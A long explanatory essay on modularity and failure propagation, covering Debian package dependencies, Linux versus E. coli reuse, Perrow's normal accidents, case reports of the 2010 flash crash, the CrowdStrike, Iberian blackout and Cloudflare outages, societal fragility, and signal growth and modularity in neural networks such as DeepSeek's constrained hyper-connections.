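Over the ten releases, the share of packages that the computer could install fell from 96% to 71%. But in eight of the ten, the share was significantly higher than in networks with shuffled dependencies. Modules could produce this benefit by limiting how many others each package needs. If every needed package has a 1% chance of being unavailable, a package that needs 20 others has an 82% chance of working, compared with 37% for one that needs 100.

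However, the test does not isolate the effect of modularity. The benefit was much larger in the last three releases, although these were less modular than the sixth by the researchers' measure. Meanwhile, the share of conflicts inside modules had risen from 50% to 74%. Shuffling moved the dependencies but left the conflicts in place, so it also changed which conflicts could block which packages.

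The share of packages that the computer could not install, 29%, overstates the harm to users because a rejected package does not always mean a lost function. *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network* (2020), which covers 14 releases, explains that most conflicts are between packages that could do the same job. For example, someone who has installed one mail server may not need another.

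### The risk from shared packages

Debian is modular, but a fault in one of its most widely used packages could still affect most of the system. Fortuna and colleagues found that a few packages supported the vast majority of the others, while many packages supported only a few. A fault in a randomly chosen package would therefore usually affect little else.

A fault can reach several modules even when a network's modularity score, Q, is high. *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network* reports that Debian's networks combine high modularity with short paths between packages. Shared packages can provide such paths, because a fault in one can spread directly to each module that uses it.

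Sharing packages can also change how failures are spread across years without changing the average number. Suppose each of 1,000 programs needs 50 packages, and each package has a 0.1% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. Each program has about a 5% chance of failing that year. If the programs use separate packages, about 49 fail every year. If they all use the same 50, none fail in about 95% of years, and all 1,000 fail in the other 5%. An organisation that can replace 49 programs a year but not 1,000 would prefer separate packages.

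Using separate packages means maintaining 50,000 of them instead of 50 shared ones. If maintainers have less time for each package, each may be more likely to have a fault. Sharing could then lower the average number of failures while making the worst year much worse.

### Reuse in Linux and *E. coli*

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems*, compared the effects of reuse in Linux and the bacterium *E. coli*. They studied the Linux call graph, which records which functions call which others, and the *E. coli* network through which some genes control others. Both networks are control hierarchies, so the researchers divided the components into master regulators at the top, middle managers, and workhorses at the bottom. Gerstein (2009) presents the following figures from the study in *Biological Network Analysis*.

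| | *E. coli* gene regulation | Linux call graph |
|---|---|---|
| Master regulators | 4.6% | 29.6% |
| Middle managers | 5.1% | 58.2% |
| Workhorses | 90.2% | 12.3% |
| Number of modules | 64 | 3,665 |
| Average overlap between modules | 4.3% | 80.7% |
| Average share of modules containing a component | 3.5% | 8.4% |
| Highest share of modules containing a component | 15.6% | 87.5% |

A module here is a master regulator and the components below it, so one component can belong to many modules. In *E. coli*, the average component belongs to about two modules. In Linux, the average function belongs to about 300, and the most heavily reused function belongs to about 3,200. One heavily reused function is printk, which other parts of Linux call to print messages.

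Linux is top-heavy because many high-level functions call the same small set of general ones. An average can hide the risk this creates. If A, B, C and D in the five-part program all used E and nothing else, propagation cost would fall from 44% to 36%, but a change to E could reach the whole program. The maximum reach is therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

Yan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two networks to robustness in biology and cost-effectiveness in software. According to Gerstein, independent modules are more robust but less economical, because the system needs separate tools for different tasks. Shared components remove that need, but if one breaks, the whole system is harmed, and changing any module may require changing a component that many others use.

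They also found that Linux's general functions change rapidly, whereas natural selection tightly constrains changes to the most connected genes in *E. coli*. Programmers can revise a shared function and fix the code that depends on it before releasing a new version, but a bacterium has no similar opportunity to compensate for a harmful mutation in a highly connected gene. The risk of relying on shared components therefore depends partly on how quickly someone can repair them.

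The comparison doesn't show that *E. coli* is less fragile overall. The gene network shows only which genes control others, and leaves out most of the machinery that all genes share. For example, ribosomes make every protein in the cell. If the network included them as components that every gene needs, its modules would overlap much more. In Klosik and colleagues' model, small disturbances that began among the genes of *E. coli* typically spread through the whole system, so modules with little overlap did not reliably contain them.

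### Why engineers build modules

Engineers build modules for reasons other than containing faults. *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (2006) gives three general purposes: making complexity manageable, letting people work in parallel, and accommodating future uncertainty.

The computer scientist David Parnas argued in 1972 that each module should hide a design decision that is likely to change, such as the format in which a program stores its data. Programmers can then change the format without rewriting the rest of the program. However, hiding the decision does not necessarily keep a failure from spreading. If the module that stores the data crashes, every part that needs the data may stop working.

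Modules also let engineers keep improvements to one part while discarding failures in another. Whitney (2002), in *Physical Limits to Modularity*, cites Baldwin and Clark's argument that modularity creates value by giving people more opportunities to innovate. Suppose a team redesigns ten parts of a product, and each new part is equally likely to add or subtract $1 million of value. If the parts are independent modules, the team can keep only the good ones, and the average gain is $5 million. If it must accept or reject all ten together, the average gain is about $1.2 million. So a company could have a strong reason to build modules even if no part ever broke.

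The structure of an organisation may also shape its products. Melvin Conway argued in 1968 that organisations produce designs that copy their own patterns of communication. Two teams that rarely talk, for example, will find it easier to build two parts that need little coordination. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak point out in *Exploring the Duality* that several architectures may meet the same requirements, so the organisation can influence which one is chosen. The first versions of Linux and Mozilla fit this explanation, but the redesign of Mozilla shows that managers can also choose an architecture for other reasons.

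One such reason is to attract contributors. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* argues that efforts to release proprietary software to the public are likely to fail unless the software has an "architecture for participation". A volunteer who must understand the whole program before changing one part may never start. Modularity can therefore spread because it makes a product easier to work on, and any protection from faults may be a side effect.

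### Why machines are less modular than chips

Whitney argues that physical laws prevent many machines from being as modular as computer chips. A chip can use very little power because it only processes signals, but a jet engine or a car transmission has to carry large amounts because its purpose is to deliver power.

Whitney estimates that about 300 people can develop a microprocessor with 3 million parts in three years, but that an airplane with 3 million parts may take 5,000 people five years. By these estimates, the chip takes 900 person-years and the airplane takes 25,000, or about 28 times as much work per part. Chip designers combine standard parts that they have already tested, while aircraft designers have to design and test thousands of distinct parts.

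Chip designers can rely on standard parts partly because a chip corrects small errors at every step, which keeps them from accumulating even though the parts are connected. In Whitney's example, the chip treats any voltage between 0 and 0.5 as 0. If each step added 0.3 volts of noise, the error would reach 3 volts after ten steps without correction. If the chip restores the signal to 0 at every step, the error never exceeds 0.3 volts.

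Machines have much less room for error. According to Whitney, engineers have to balance the rotor of a jet engine to within 0.01% or better, or it will explode. Vibration, heat and other side effects can carry as much power as the machine's intended work, and designers can't block them as they would a false signal. They often spend more time on these side effects than on the machine's main functions.

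Parts that carry power also affect one another in both directions. A propeller resists the turbine that drives it, so the turbine behaves differently with the propeller attached. A part of a chip draws almost no power from the part that sends it a signal, so it behaves almost the same wherever a designer puts it. Whitney writes that a turbine and propeller would be this independent only if the turbine were as big as a house and the propeller as small as a muffin fan.

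Mechanical parts often serve several functions. The case of a car's automatic transmission supports loads, holds fluid, reduces noise and keeps the gears in position. If engineers used a separate part for each function, the transmission would be too large, too heavy or too inefficient. Hölttä, Suh and de Weck (2005), in *Tradeoff Between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products*, identify low weight, tight packaging and low power use as constraints on modularity. A portable device can therefore be hard to make fully modular even though it handles little power, because it must use that power efficiently.

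Whitney supports the argument with examples rather than measurements of many products. He concedes that real chips fall short of the ideal, because parts that produce a lot of heat can interfere with each other when close together. The argument is strongest for the inside of a machine. An airplane can have two separate engines even if neither engine is very modular.

### When modules don't help

Many machines now combine physical parts with software. In *The Failure Tolerance of Mechatronic Software Systems to Random and Targeted Attacks* (2013), Kasthurirathna, Dong and colleagues simulated such systems by joining modular hardware networks to software networks that had a few large hubs. They connected the two either at random or in a standard pattern, such as a ring or a star. Then they removed components one at a time and measured how many of the rest stayed connected in one group.

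The standard patterns were not significantly more tolerant of failures than random connections. The most damaging strategy was to remove the components that lay on the largest number of shortest paths between other components. In a modular system, these are often the few components that join the modules, so protecting them may matter more than protecting the components with the most links.

However, this measure may understate the robustness of modular systems. If a network splits into two equal halves, its largest connected group shrinks by half, even if both halves still work. The measure can also overstate robustness, because an engine may stop working after losing one essential part while everything else remains connected. Kasthurirathna and colleagues cite other research suggesting that modular systems are highly robust only when failures stay inside their modules or when components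 are connected by alternative paths.

Dividing a design too finely can also keep engineers from finding a working version. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, note that recent writing had tended to present modularity as at least a partial solution to the problem of designing and managing complex systems. One reason it is only partial is that some choices have to fit together. Suppose one team chooses the size of a bolt and another chooses the size of its hole, starting with a 5 mm bolt and a 6 mm hole. Each week, both teams change their part to match the other team's latest design. The two sizes swap every week, so the parts never fit.

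A single team responsible for both parts could fix the mismatch in a week. The two teams could also agree on a standard size in advance, but only if they knew that their choices depended on each other.

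## Case reports of failures that spread

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents even if their parts and operators are as good as anyone can expect. He developed the theory after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve there stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed, and they reduced the emergency water supply.

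Perrow thought such accidents require both interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, small failures can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can work out what is wrong. Perrow classed nuclear plants as having both properties. Dams are tightly coupled but fairly simple. In a university, which is complex, a mistake in one department can usually wait until next week.

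Perrow also doubted that anyone could manage such a system well. Operators facing a strange combination of failures need freedom to improvise, but tight coupling requires them to follow a central plan immediately. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds new interactions. He concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power.

### High reliability and near misses

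Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied by studying organisations that seemed to manage both conditions. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Routine decisions follow rank, but when the pace rises, authority shifts to whoever knows most about the problem. Even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. Constant training and overlapping checks make up for the lack of slack.

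Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because no accidental nuclear war had occurred. But Sagan found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin, the alarm that sounded there was the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

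Sagan concluded that the record supported Perrow more than his critics. But the officer did stop the planes, so the incident could also count as a success for reliability. Neither side had specified how many near misses would count against its theory. Complexity and coupling are also hard to measure, which makes it tempting to call a system complex and tightly coupled after it has failed.

One part of tight coupling is measurable, though, by comparing how long a failure takes to spread with how long people or machines take to stop it. Official and first-hand reports on four recent failures give both times.

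### The US stock market on 6 May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, describes this crash. At 2:32 pm, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

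High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders accounted for about half of all trading but added only about 200 contracts to their holdings. The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Other traders bought the cheap contracts while selling shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

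At 2:45:28, an automatic mechanism at the futures exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied and then recovered. The pause did not cover individual shares. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some falling shares, but traders could send their orders to other exchanges. Many firms had already shut down their automated trading because prices were moving so much. With few real offers left, some shares traded at one cent and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

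Regulators then required all exchanges to pause trading in a large company's shares simultaneously for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. They later replaced this rule with limits on how far a price can move before trading pauses. They also lowered the market-wide fall that triggers a halt in all trading from 10% to 7%, and banned the placeholder offers that had produced the absurd prices.

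### Whether trading halts work

A trading halt stops one sale from triggering the next. If automated sales are driving the fall, even a few seconds may be enough to end the cycle and let buyers return. The E-Mini's recovery fits this explanation, although nobody can know what the price would have done without the pause.

Traders who expect a halt may sell earlier to avoid being unable to sell later. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that these early sales can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. On 27 October 1997, the US market halted at 2:36 pm, after the Dow Jones index had fallen 350 points. When trading resumed half an hour later, the index fell another 200 points in less than 25 minutes, triggering a second halt. SEC staff reported that some traders had hurried to sell before the second halt.

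In January 2016, a new rule in China paused stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit the 5% threshold on two days, and both times it hit the 7% threshold within minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. The thresholds were so close that after the first halt, investors had good reason to rush to sell before the market closed for the day.

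Bad news alone can make prices fall quickly, so these falls don't prove a magnet effect. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that Taiwanese share prices accelerated towards the upper daily limit, but there was only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower one. The US market halted four times in March 2020, and a working group that included the exchanges found no significant magnet effect. The exchanges run the halts, so an independent study would be more convincing.

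Trading halts can also prevent mispricing from being corrected. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they couldn't do this reliably while trading in the fund or some of those shares was halted.

The case for trading halts is therefore strongest for very fast automated loops. The evidence is mixed for slower selling by people who have reasons to sell, and there the details of the rule may matter more than whether a halt exists.

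### CrowdStrike and common-cause failure

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike explained the fault in its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* the following month. The update required the company's software to check 21 values, but the software supplied only 20, and it crashed when it tried to read the missing one. Earlier updates of this kind had never used the 21st value, so nobody had noticed the mismatch.

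CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes it reached computers in airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. The software runs in the core of Windows, so its failure crashed the whole computer, and many computers crashed again whenever they restarted. Withdrawing the update prevented crashes on other computers but did not repair the ones already affected, many of which staff had to fix by hand. It took about ten days for 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to come back online.

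Macs and Linux computers kept working because the update was only for Windows. Customers could already delay new versions of CrowdStrike's software, but not the small data files that told it what to look for. CrowdStrike later began releasing those files in stages, gave customers more control over them, and added checks on the number of inputs.

This was a common-cause failure, in which separate parts fail together because they share a component, a design or an input. An airline's computers and a hospital's computers crashed because both received the same file, so cutting every link between the airline and the hospital would have made no difference.

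Shared causes of failure also make backups less useful. Suppose a computer has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If failures are independent, the chance that it and its backup both fail is 0.01%. But if a tenth of each computer's failures come from a cause that stops both, the chance is about 0.11%, 11 times as high. Adding a third identical computer lowers the chance that all fail only to 0.10%, because the shared cause would stop that one too.

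Using different designs helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. Knight and Leveson (1986) had programmers write 27 versions of the same program independently. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, presumably because programmers find the same things difficult.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The power plants of Spain and Portugal affected one another directly, unlike CrowdStrike's customers. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate the blackout. The timeline combines ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

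| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in the Granada region disconnects, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
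| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting power to France |

The plants disconnected because the voltage was too high. Voltage in a grid depends on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the lines without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and some generators absorb it. When one of these generators disconnected, the voltage rose, causing others to disconnect to prevent damage.

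Earlier that day, operators had stopped two oscillations in the grid, partly by switching on extra lines and reducing the flow to France. These measures also raised the voltage, but it stayed within the permitted range. That range left little margin before generators could disconnect. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, while generators could disconnect at 435 or 440, according to Meyer-Tien in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. Portugal's upper limit was 420 kilovolts.

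Operators had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but they had to connect it by hand. At 12:32, about 42% of its capacity in Spain was still unconnected, and they had no time to connect it. The official scale for classifying incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after more than 30 seconds, so the 16 seconds for which the voltage in Spain exceeded the limit did not count, according to *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces part of the panel's full report.

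The grid did have a fast automatic defence called load shedding. If generators suddenly fail, demand exceeds supply and the frequency of the current falls. Switches then disconnect some customers so that the remaining generators can supply the others. For example, if a grid loses 10% of its generation, disconnecting 10% of demand can keep the rest supplied.

Disconnecting customers, known as load shedding, helps when power is short, but in Spain high voltage caused the shortage. Load shedding reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage further. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reports the Spanish government's finding that load shedding may have contributed to the problem. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reported that its defences activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind.

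Separation from the rest of the European grid did not prevent the blackout in Spain and Portugal. A small part of south-western France also lost power briefly, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports no significant disturbance elsewhere in Europe. Once operators restored the connections, power from France and Morocco helped them restart the Spanish grid. Restoration took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain.

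The chair of ENTSO-E's board told Reuters that even doubling the capacity of the links to other countries would not have prevented the blackout, The Sun Malaysia reports. The panel instead recommended better voltage control, different settings for disconnecting generators, and defence plans that can handle fast changes in voltage.

### Cloudflare and staged release

Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects other organisations' websites, published an account of its outage of 18 November 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database, partly so that one user's faulty request would be less likely to affect others. The change caused duplicate entries in a file listing the features that a machine-learning model uses to recognise automated visitors. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it over the limit of 200, and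 the software that handles web traffic crashed when it read the file.

Cloudflare's customers saw the first errors at 11:28, and an automatic test detected them at 11:31, but staff did not stop the bad files until 14:24. Most traffic recovered by 14:30 and all services by 17:06. Configuration files can reach 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds, so the test detected the errors too late to prevent the spread. Staff spent most of the remaining delay finding the cause.

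The database produced a new file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the whole network kept recovering and failing again, which made staff suspect an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down by coincidence. This is close to what Perrow meant by interactive complexity. Security systems also kept some employees from the tools they needed, and many customers could not log in because the login page relied on a service that had failed.

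The system for recognising automated visitors was nominally a separate module, but the main software failed whenever that module failed. The same bad file did less damage in an older version of the software, which gave customers wrong scores for their visitors but no error pages.

Cloudflare (2026) describes the changes that followed. Most configuration files now go to a small share of traffic first, and the system automatically withdraws a file if errors increase. If the software can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good one. The company has also begun to run separate copies (which engineers often call cells) of some services for different groups of customers.

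Staged release limits how far a fault can spread before it is detected. Suppose an update goes to 1% of servers immediately, 10% after half an hour, 50% after an hour, and the rest after an hour and a half. A fault that appears within minutes affects 1% of servers, and one that takes 45 minutes affects 10%. A fault that appears only on a certain date could pass every stage and then affect every server at once.

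Cells, which are separate copies of a system, limit damage because a crash in one need not affect the others. But if every cell receives the same bad file at once, they will all fail, as CrowdStrike's customers did. Operators therefore need to release shared updates to the cells in stages.

An outage at Cloudflare shows the benefit of slower spread. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automated task that was meant to remove a few blocks of customers' internet addresses. Because of a bug, it started removing all of them, one after another. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had removed about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. At that rate, removing them all would have taken more than three hours. If the change had taken effect everywhere in seconds, the engineer would have been too late to prevent any of the removals.

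The task was part of the programme to make Cloudflare safer and was meant to replace a risky manual procedure. Engineers deployed it before the new checks on such changes were ready. Perrow's warning about safety measures applies, although the outage was much smaller than the one in November.

Releasing updates slowly also delays any protection they provide. Cloudflare refreshes its file on automated visitors every few minutes because attackers keep changing their methods. On 5 December 2025, it rushed out a change to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw, and the change broke 28% of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes. A slower release would have limited that damage but left customers exposed to the flaw for longer. In some services, Cloudflare now sends updates to free customers first, which protects paying customers partly by exposing free customers to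 faulty updates before them.

### The failures that nobody investigates

All four cases involved close connections, rapid spread or shared components, but this doesn't show how much these features raise the risk of failure. Suppose 18 of 20 large blackouts happened in densely connected grids. If 90% of all grids are densely connected, we would expect 18 even if dense connections made no difference.

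Cases chosen because a system failed also leave out the times when the same connections helped. A link between two grids may carry emergency power on a hundred days and spread a failure on one, and a study of only that day would make the link look harmful. These cases also can't show how often load shedding or staged release succeeds. ENTSO-E's expert panels, for example, investigate only incidents in the two most serious classes.

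Investigators can also miss causes. Five years after the 2010 crash, US prosecutors charged a London trader with placing large orders that day without intending to fill them. The regulators' report had not mentioned him, and economists still disagree about how much he contributed.

Better evidence would come from records of every disturbance, including small ones, and of the design of the system where each began. Cloudflare, for instance, could count how many faulty updates reach only the first stage. Researchers could then compare these counts between services with different boundaries or release speeds.

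### Whether societies become more fragile

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim argues that the problem extends to whole societies. He proposes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, societies will become more fragile until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

He argues first that the more things a farm depends on, the more likely it is that at least one will be unavailable, as with the software packages in Debian. A family farm once needed a blacksmith and draft animals, whereas a modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers. Having backups reduces the risk.

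Manheim then argues that firms will buy too few backups, because much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance each year of a failure that would cost it $10 million and everyone else $90 million. A backup that prevents the failure costs $500,000 a year. It saves society $1 million a year on average but saves the firm only $100,000, so a firm that considers only its own costs won't buy it.

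Dependence can also be hard to see. Car makers used several paint companies to protect their supplies, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all of these companies bought a pigment from the same factory. Manheim thinks moderate investment in safety may make the eventual failure worse, because during a long period without failures people build more on top of a weak system and forget how to manage without it.

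The Iberian blackout supports the part about incentives. ENTSO-E found that generators in Spain faced no economic penalty for failing to absorb the required reactive power. The way most wind and solar plants operated prevented them from adjusting to voltage changes, although rules had for many years required them to have this ability. Spain planned to start using it only in late 2025, according to EPRI (2025), a US research institute for the electricity industry. Cloudflare, too, was still sending configuration files everywhere at once 16 months after CrowdStrike's outage exposed the danger.

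But all four failures led to new safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with a steady rise in fragility. Aviation is a stronger counterexample. Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, and air travel has become much more complex since he wrote. Yet Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) calculated that the risk of death per passenger boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

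Manheim himself discusses a similar counterexample, computer networks, which are not especially fragile because engineers designed them to tolerate faults. He replies that such designs protect only against the faults engineers expect, which is the "robust, yet fragile" pattern that Carlson and Doyle described. Load shedding in Spain fits this reply well, since it could handle a shortage of power but not excess voltage.

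Safeguards can also create new dangers, as airbags did for small children. Crutchfield (2020), in *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems*, gives the example of portfolio insurance, a method of limiting investors' losses that contributed to the stock market crash of October 1987. It required investors to sell when prices fell. This could protect one fund, but when many funds sold together, they pushed prices down further. Crutchfield concludes that fragility is inherent in complex social and technological systems, because parts that were once independent come to depend on one another as a system grows. His examples show that safeguards can create new dangers, but not that these dangers usually outweigh the benefits.

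People may also weaken safeguards once the memory of a failure fades. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States imposed stricter rules on banks, but in 2018 Congress relaxed them for many medium-sized ones. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that weaker rules and supervision had contributed. Competition could also weaken safeguards without a change in the law, if customers choose suppliers that deliver updates faster or charge less because they keep fewer reserves.

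Manheim gives good reasons to expect too little investment in safety, but his conclusion that collapse becomes almost certain also requires two further conditions. Safeguards would have to fall behind new dangers indefinitely in at least one system that society cannot replace, and a failure there would have to spread widely enough to prevent recovery. Aviation regulators can learn from a long record of accidents. No such record exists for failures that could end a civilisation, so aviation's success is only limited evidence that people would prevent them.

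## Experiments on modularity and signal growth inside neural networks

Experiments on artificial neural networks can test causes more directly than accident reports can. These networks consist of simple units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the signals from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds the products and passes on a result. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. A large language model, the kind of network behind AI chatbots, has billions of weights.

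### How signals grow from layer to layer

A signal multiplied by 1.1 at every layer grows to about 13,800 times its original size after 100 layers, while one multiplied by 0.9 shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size. During training, a computer works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how each weight should change, and these corrections grow or shrink from layer to layer in the same way. By the early layers, they can become so large that training is unstable, or too small to have any effect.

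Suppose each neuron simply adds the signals it receives from 400 others through random weights, which average zero and have a typical size of σ. The contributions partly cancel, so each layer multiplies the typical signal by about σ√400, or 20σ. This factor is 1 when σ is 0.05, 1.1 when σ is 0.055 and 0.9 when σ is 0.045. Over many layers, a 10% change in the weights is therefore enough to make signals explode or vanish.

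May's criterion for ecosystems, σ√(SC) < d, also multiplies the typical strength of an effect by the square root of the number of effects on each component. But any growth eventually matters in an ecosystem, because species keep affecting one another. A signal leaves a neural network after the last layer, so a gain of 1.1 per layer enlarges it by only 61% in a five-layer network.

Engineers commonly use normalisation to keep the gain near 1 in deep networks. It rescales the signals in a layer to a standard size, so that signals of 3 and 4 give the same result as signals of 30 and 40. This prevents growth from accumulating, but an error can still become a larger share of the signal.

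The other method, the residual connection, adds each layer's result to its input instead of replacing the input:

next signal = current signal + layer's result.

The original signal then passes through every layer with a gain of 1. The results that the layers add can still accumulate, so engineers often normalise the input to each layer's calculation. If each layer then adds at most 1 to a signal that starts at 1, the signal is at most 101 after 100 layers.

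### DeepSeek's constrained hyper-connections

Hyper-connections replace the single residual signal with several parallel streams. Each layer mixes the streams using a small matrix of weights learned in training. This improves performance, but the signal no longer passes through unchanged, and the effects of the matrices multiply from layer to layer.

In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, measured this growth in a language model with 27 billion weights and four streams. They multiplied the mixing matrices of successive layers together. They took the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the product as the gain for signals, and in any column as the gain for training corrections. The gain peaked at about 3,000, a level that a gain of only 1.14 per layer would reach after 61 layers. About 12,000 steps into training, the model's error rose suddenly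 at the same time as its corrections became unstable.

Their solution was to require each matrix to have no negative numbers and every row and column to add up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones. *cmHC* (2026), a paper on a later variant, explains that such a matrix cannot amplify the signal. The product of two such matrices is another of the same kind, so the limit holds at any depth. It applies to every network that meets the condition exactly, whereas May's criterion describes almost all large random systems.

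The computer meets this constraint only approximately because it rescales the rows and columns in turn and stops after 20 rounds. The table compares the measured gains and three of the eight test scores that Xie and colleagues report.

| | Ordinary residual connections | Hyper-connections | Constrained hyper-connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak gain along the streams | 1 | about 3,000 | about 1.6 |
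| Reasoning (BBH) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| Reading (DROP) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |

The unconstrained model still beat the ordinary one on all eight tests, so the high gain disrupted its training without ruining the result. Xie and colleagues also changed how the streams feed into and out of each layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mixing matrices. But they did show that a large model can keep the benefit of extra connections without the signal growth, though training took 6.7% longer. DeepSeek later used the method in its V4 models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

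The constraint limits how much a disturbance grows, not how fast or how far it spreads. Suppose two streams each keep 90% of their own signal in every layer and receive 10% of the other's. An error of 1 in one stream becomes 0.9 there and 0.1 in the other after one layer, and about 0.55 and 0.45 after ten. The total is still 1, but both streams now contain the error. The error also crosses the network in the same number of steps as it would without the constraint. A gain well below 1 would make errors fade, but it would weaken useful signals too.

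### Structural and functional modules

Containing an error requires some kind of boundary, such as one between modules. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) distinguishes structural modules, which depend on how the neurons connect, from functional modules, which specialise in a task and work with some independence. A network could have two structural modules that do the same job. It could also use different neurons for grammar and arithmetic even though every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer.

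The modularity score Q measures only a network's structure. To find functional modules, researchers have to record which neurons matter for each task, or disable some neurons and see which tasks the network then performs worse.

### Modules from noise

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) report in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* that noise can produce structural modules. Their networks had four inputs, four outputs and three layers of 32 neurons between them. Each output depended on only one input, so four separate groups of neurons could compute the outputs. But ordinary training didn't produce separate groups, because a network can also mix the inputs in its early layers and separate them later.

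Qian and colleagues then added random noise to the neurons' activity during training. When the noise had the same typical size in every neuron, the connections stayed mixed. When it increased with a neuron's activity, as it does in real neurons, four modules formed. Switching off a random 5% of neurons during training (dropout) also encouraged modules.

Their mathematical analysis suggests why the type of noise matters. Constant noise penalises large weights, but mixing signals need not make the weights larger. For example, two neurons can carry signals a and b separately, or they can carry (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, and in both cases the squares of the weights needed to recover a add up to 1. Noise that increases with activity penalises strong connections from active neurons. This favours modules only if the neurons are nonlinear, meaning that their response is not proportional to their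 input. In a similar network of linear neurons, the same noise left the connections mixed.

A network that mixes signals depends on irrelevant inputs cancelling exactly. If an irrelevant input reaches an output as +1 through one neuron and −1 through another, the two contributions cancel. But if each varies independently by 10%, a typical error of 0.14 remains. A modular network avoids this error because the irrelevant input has no path to that output.

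To test robustness, Qian and colleagues replaced the noise with a fixed penalty on the same combination of weights and activity, and compared it with a standard penalty on large weights. With enough training data, the networks with the new penalty became modular and made smaller errors when the researchers added noise. However, the researchers had derived the penalty from the errors that such noise causes, so it might also have reduced those errors in ways unrelated to modularity.

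The experiment is still stronger evidence than the earlier simulations of gene networks that modules arise because they lower fragility. In those simulations, disturbances only strengthened an existing tendency towards modules, whereas here the right kind of noise was enough to turn a mixed network into a modular one. But the task divided perfectly into four parts, and stronger noise made the networks less accurate as well as more modular.

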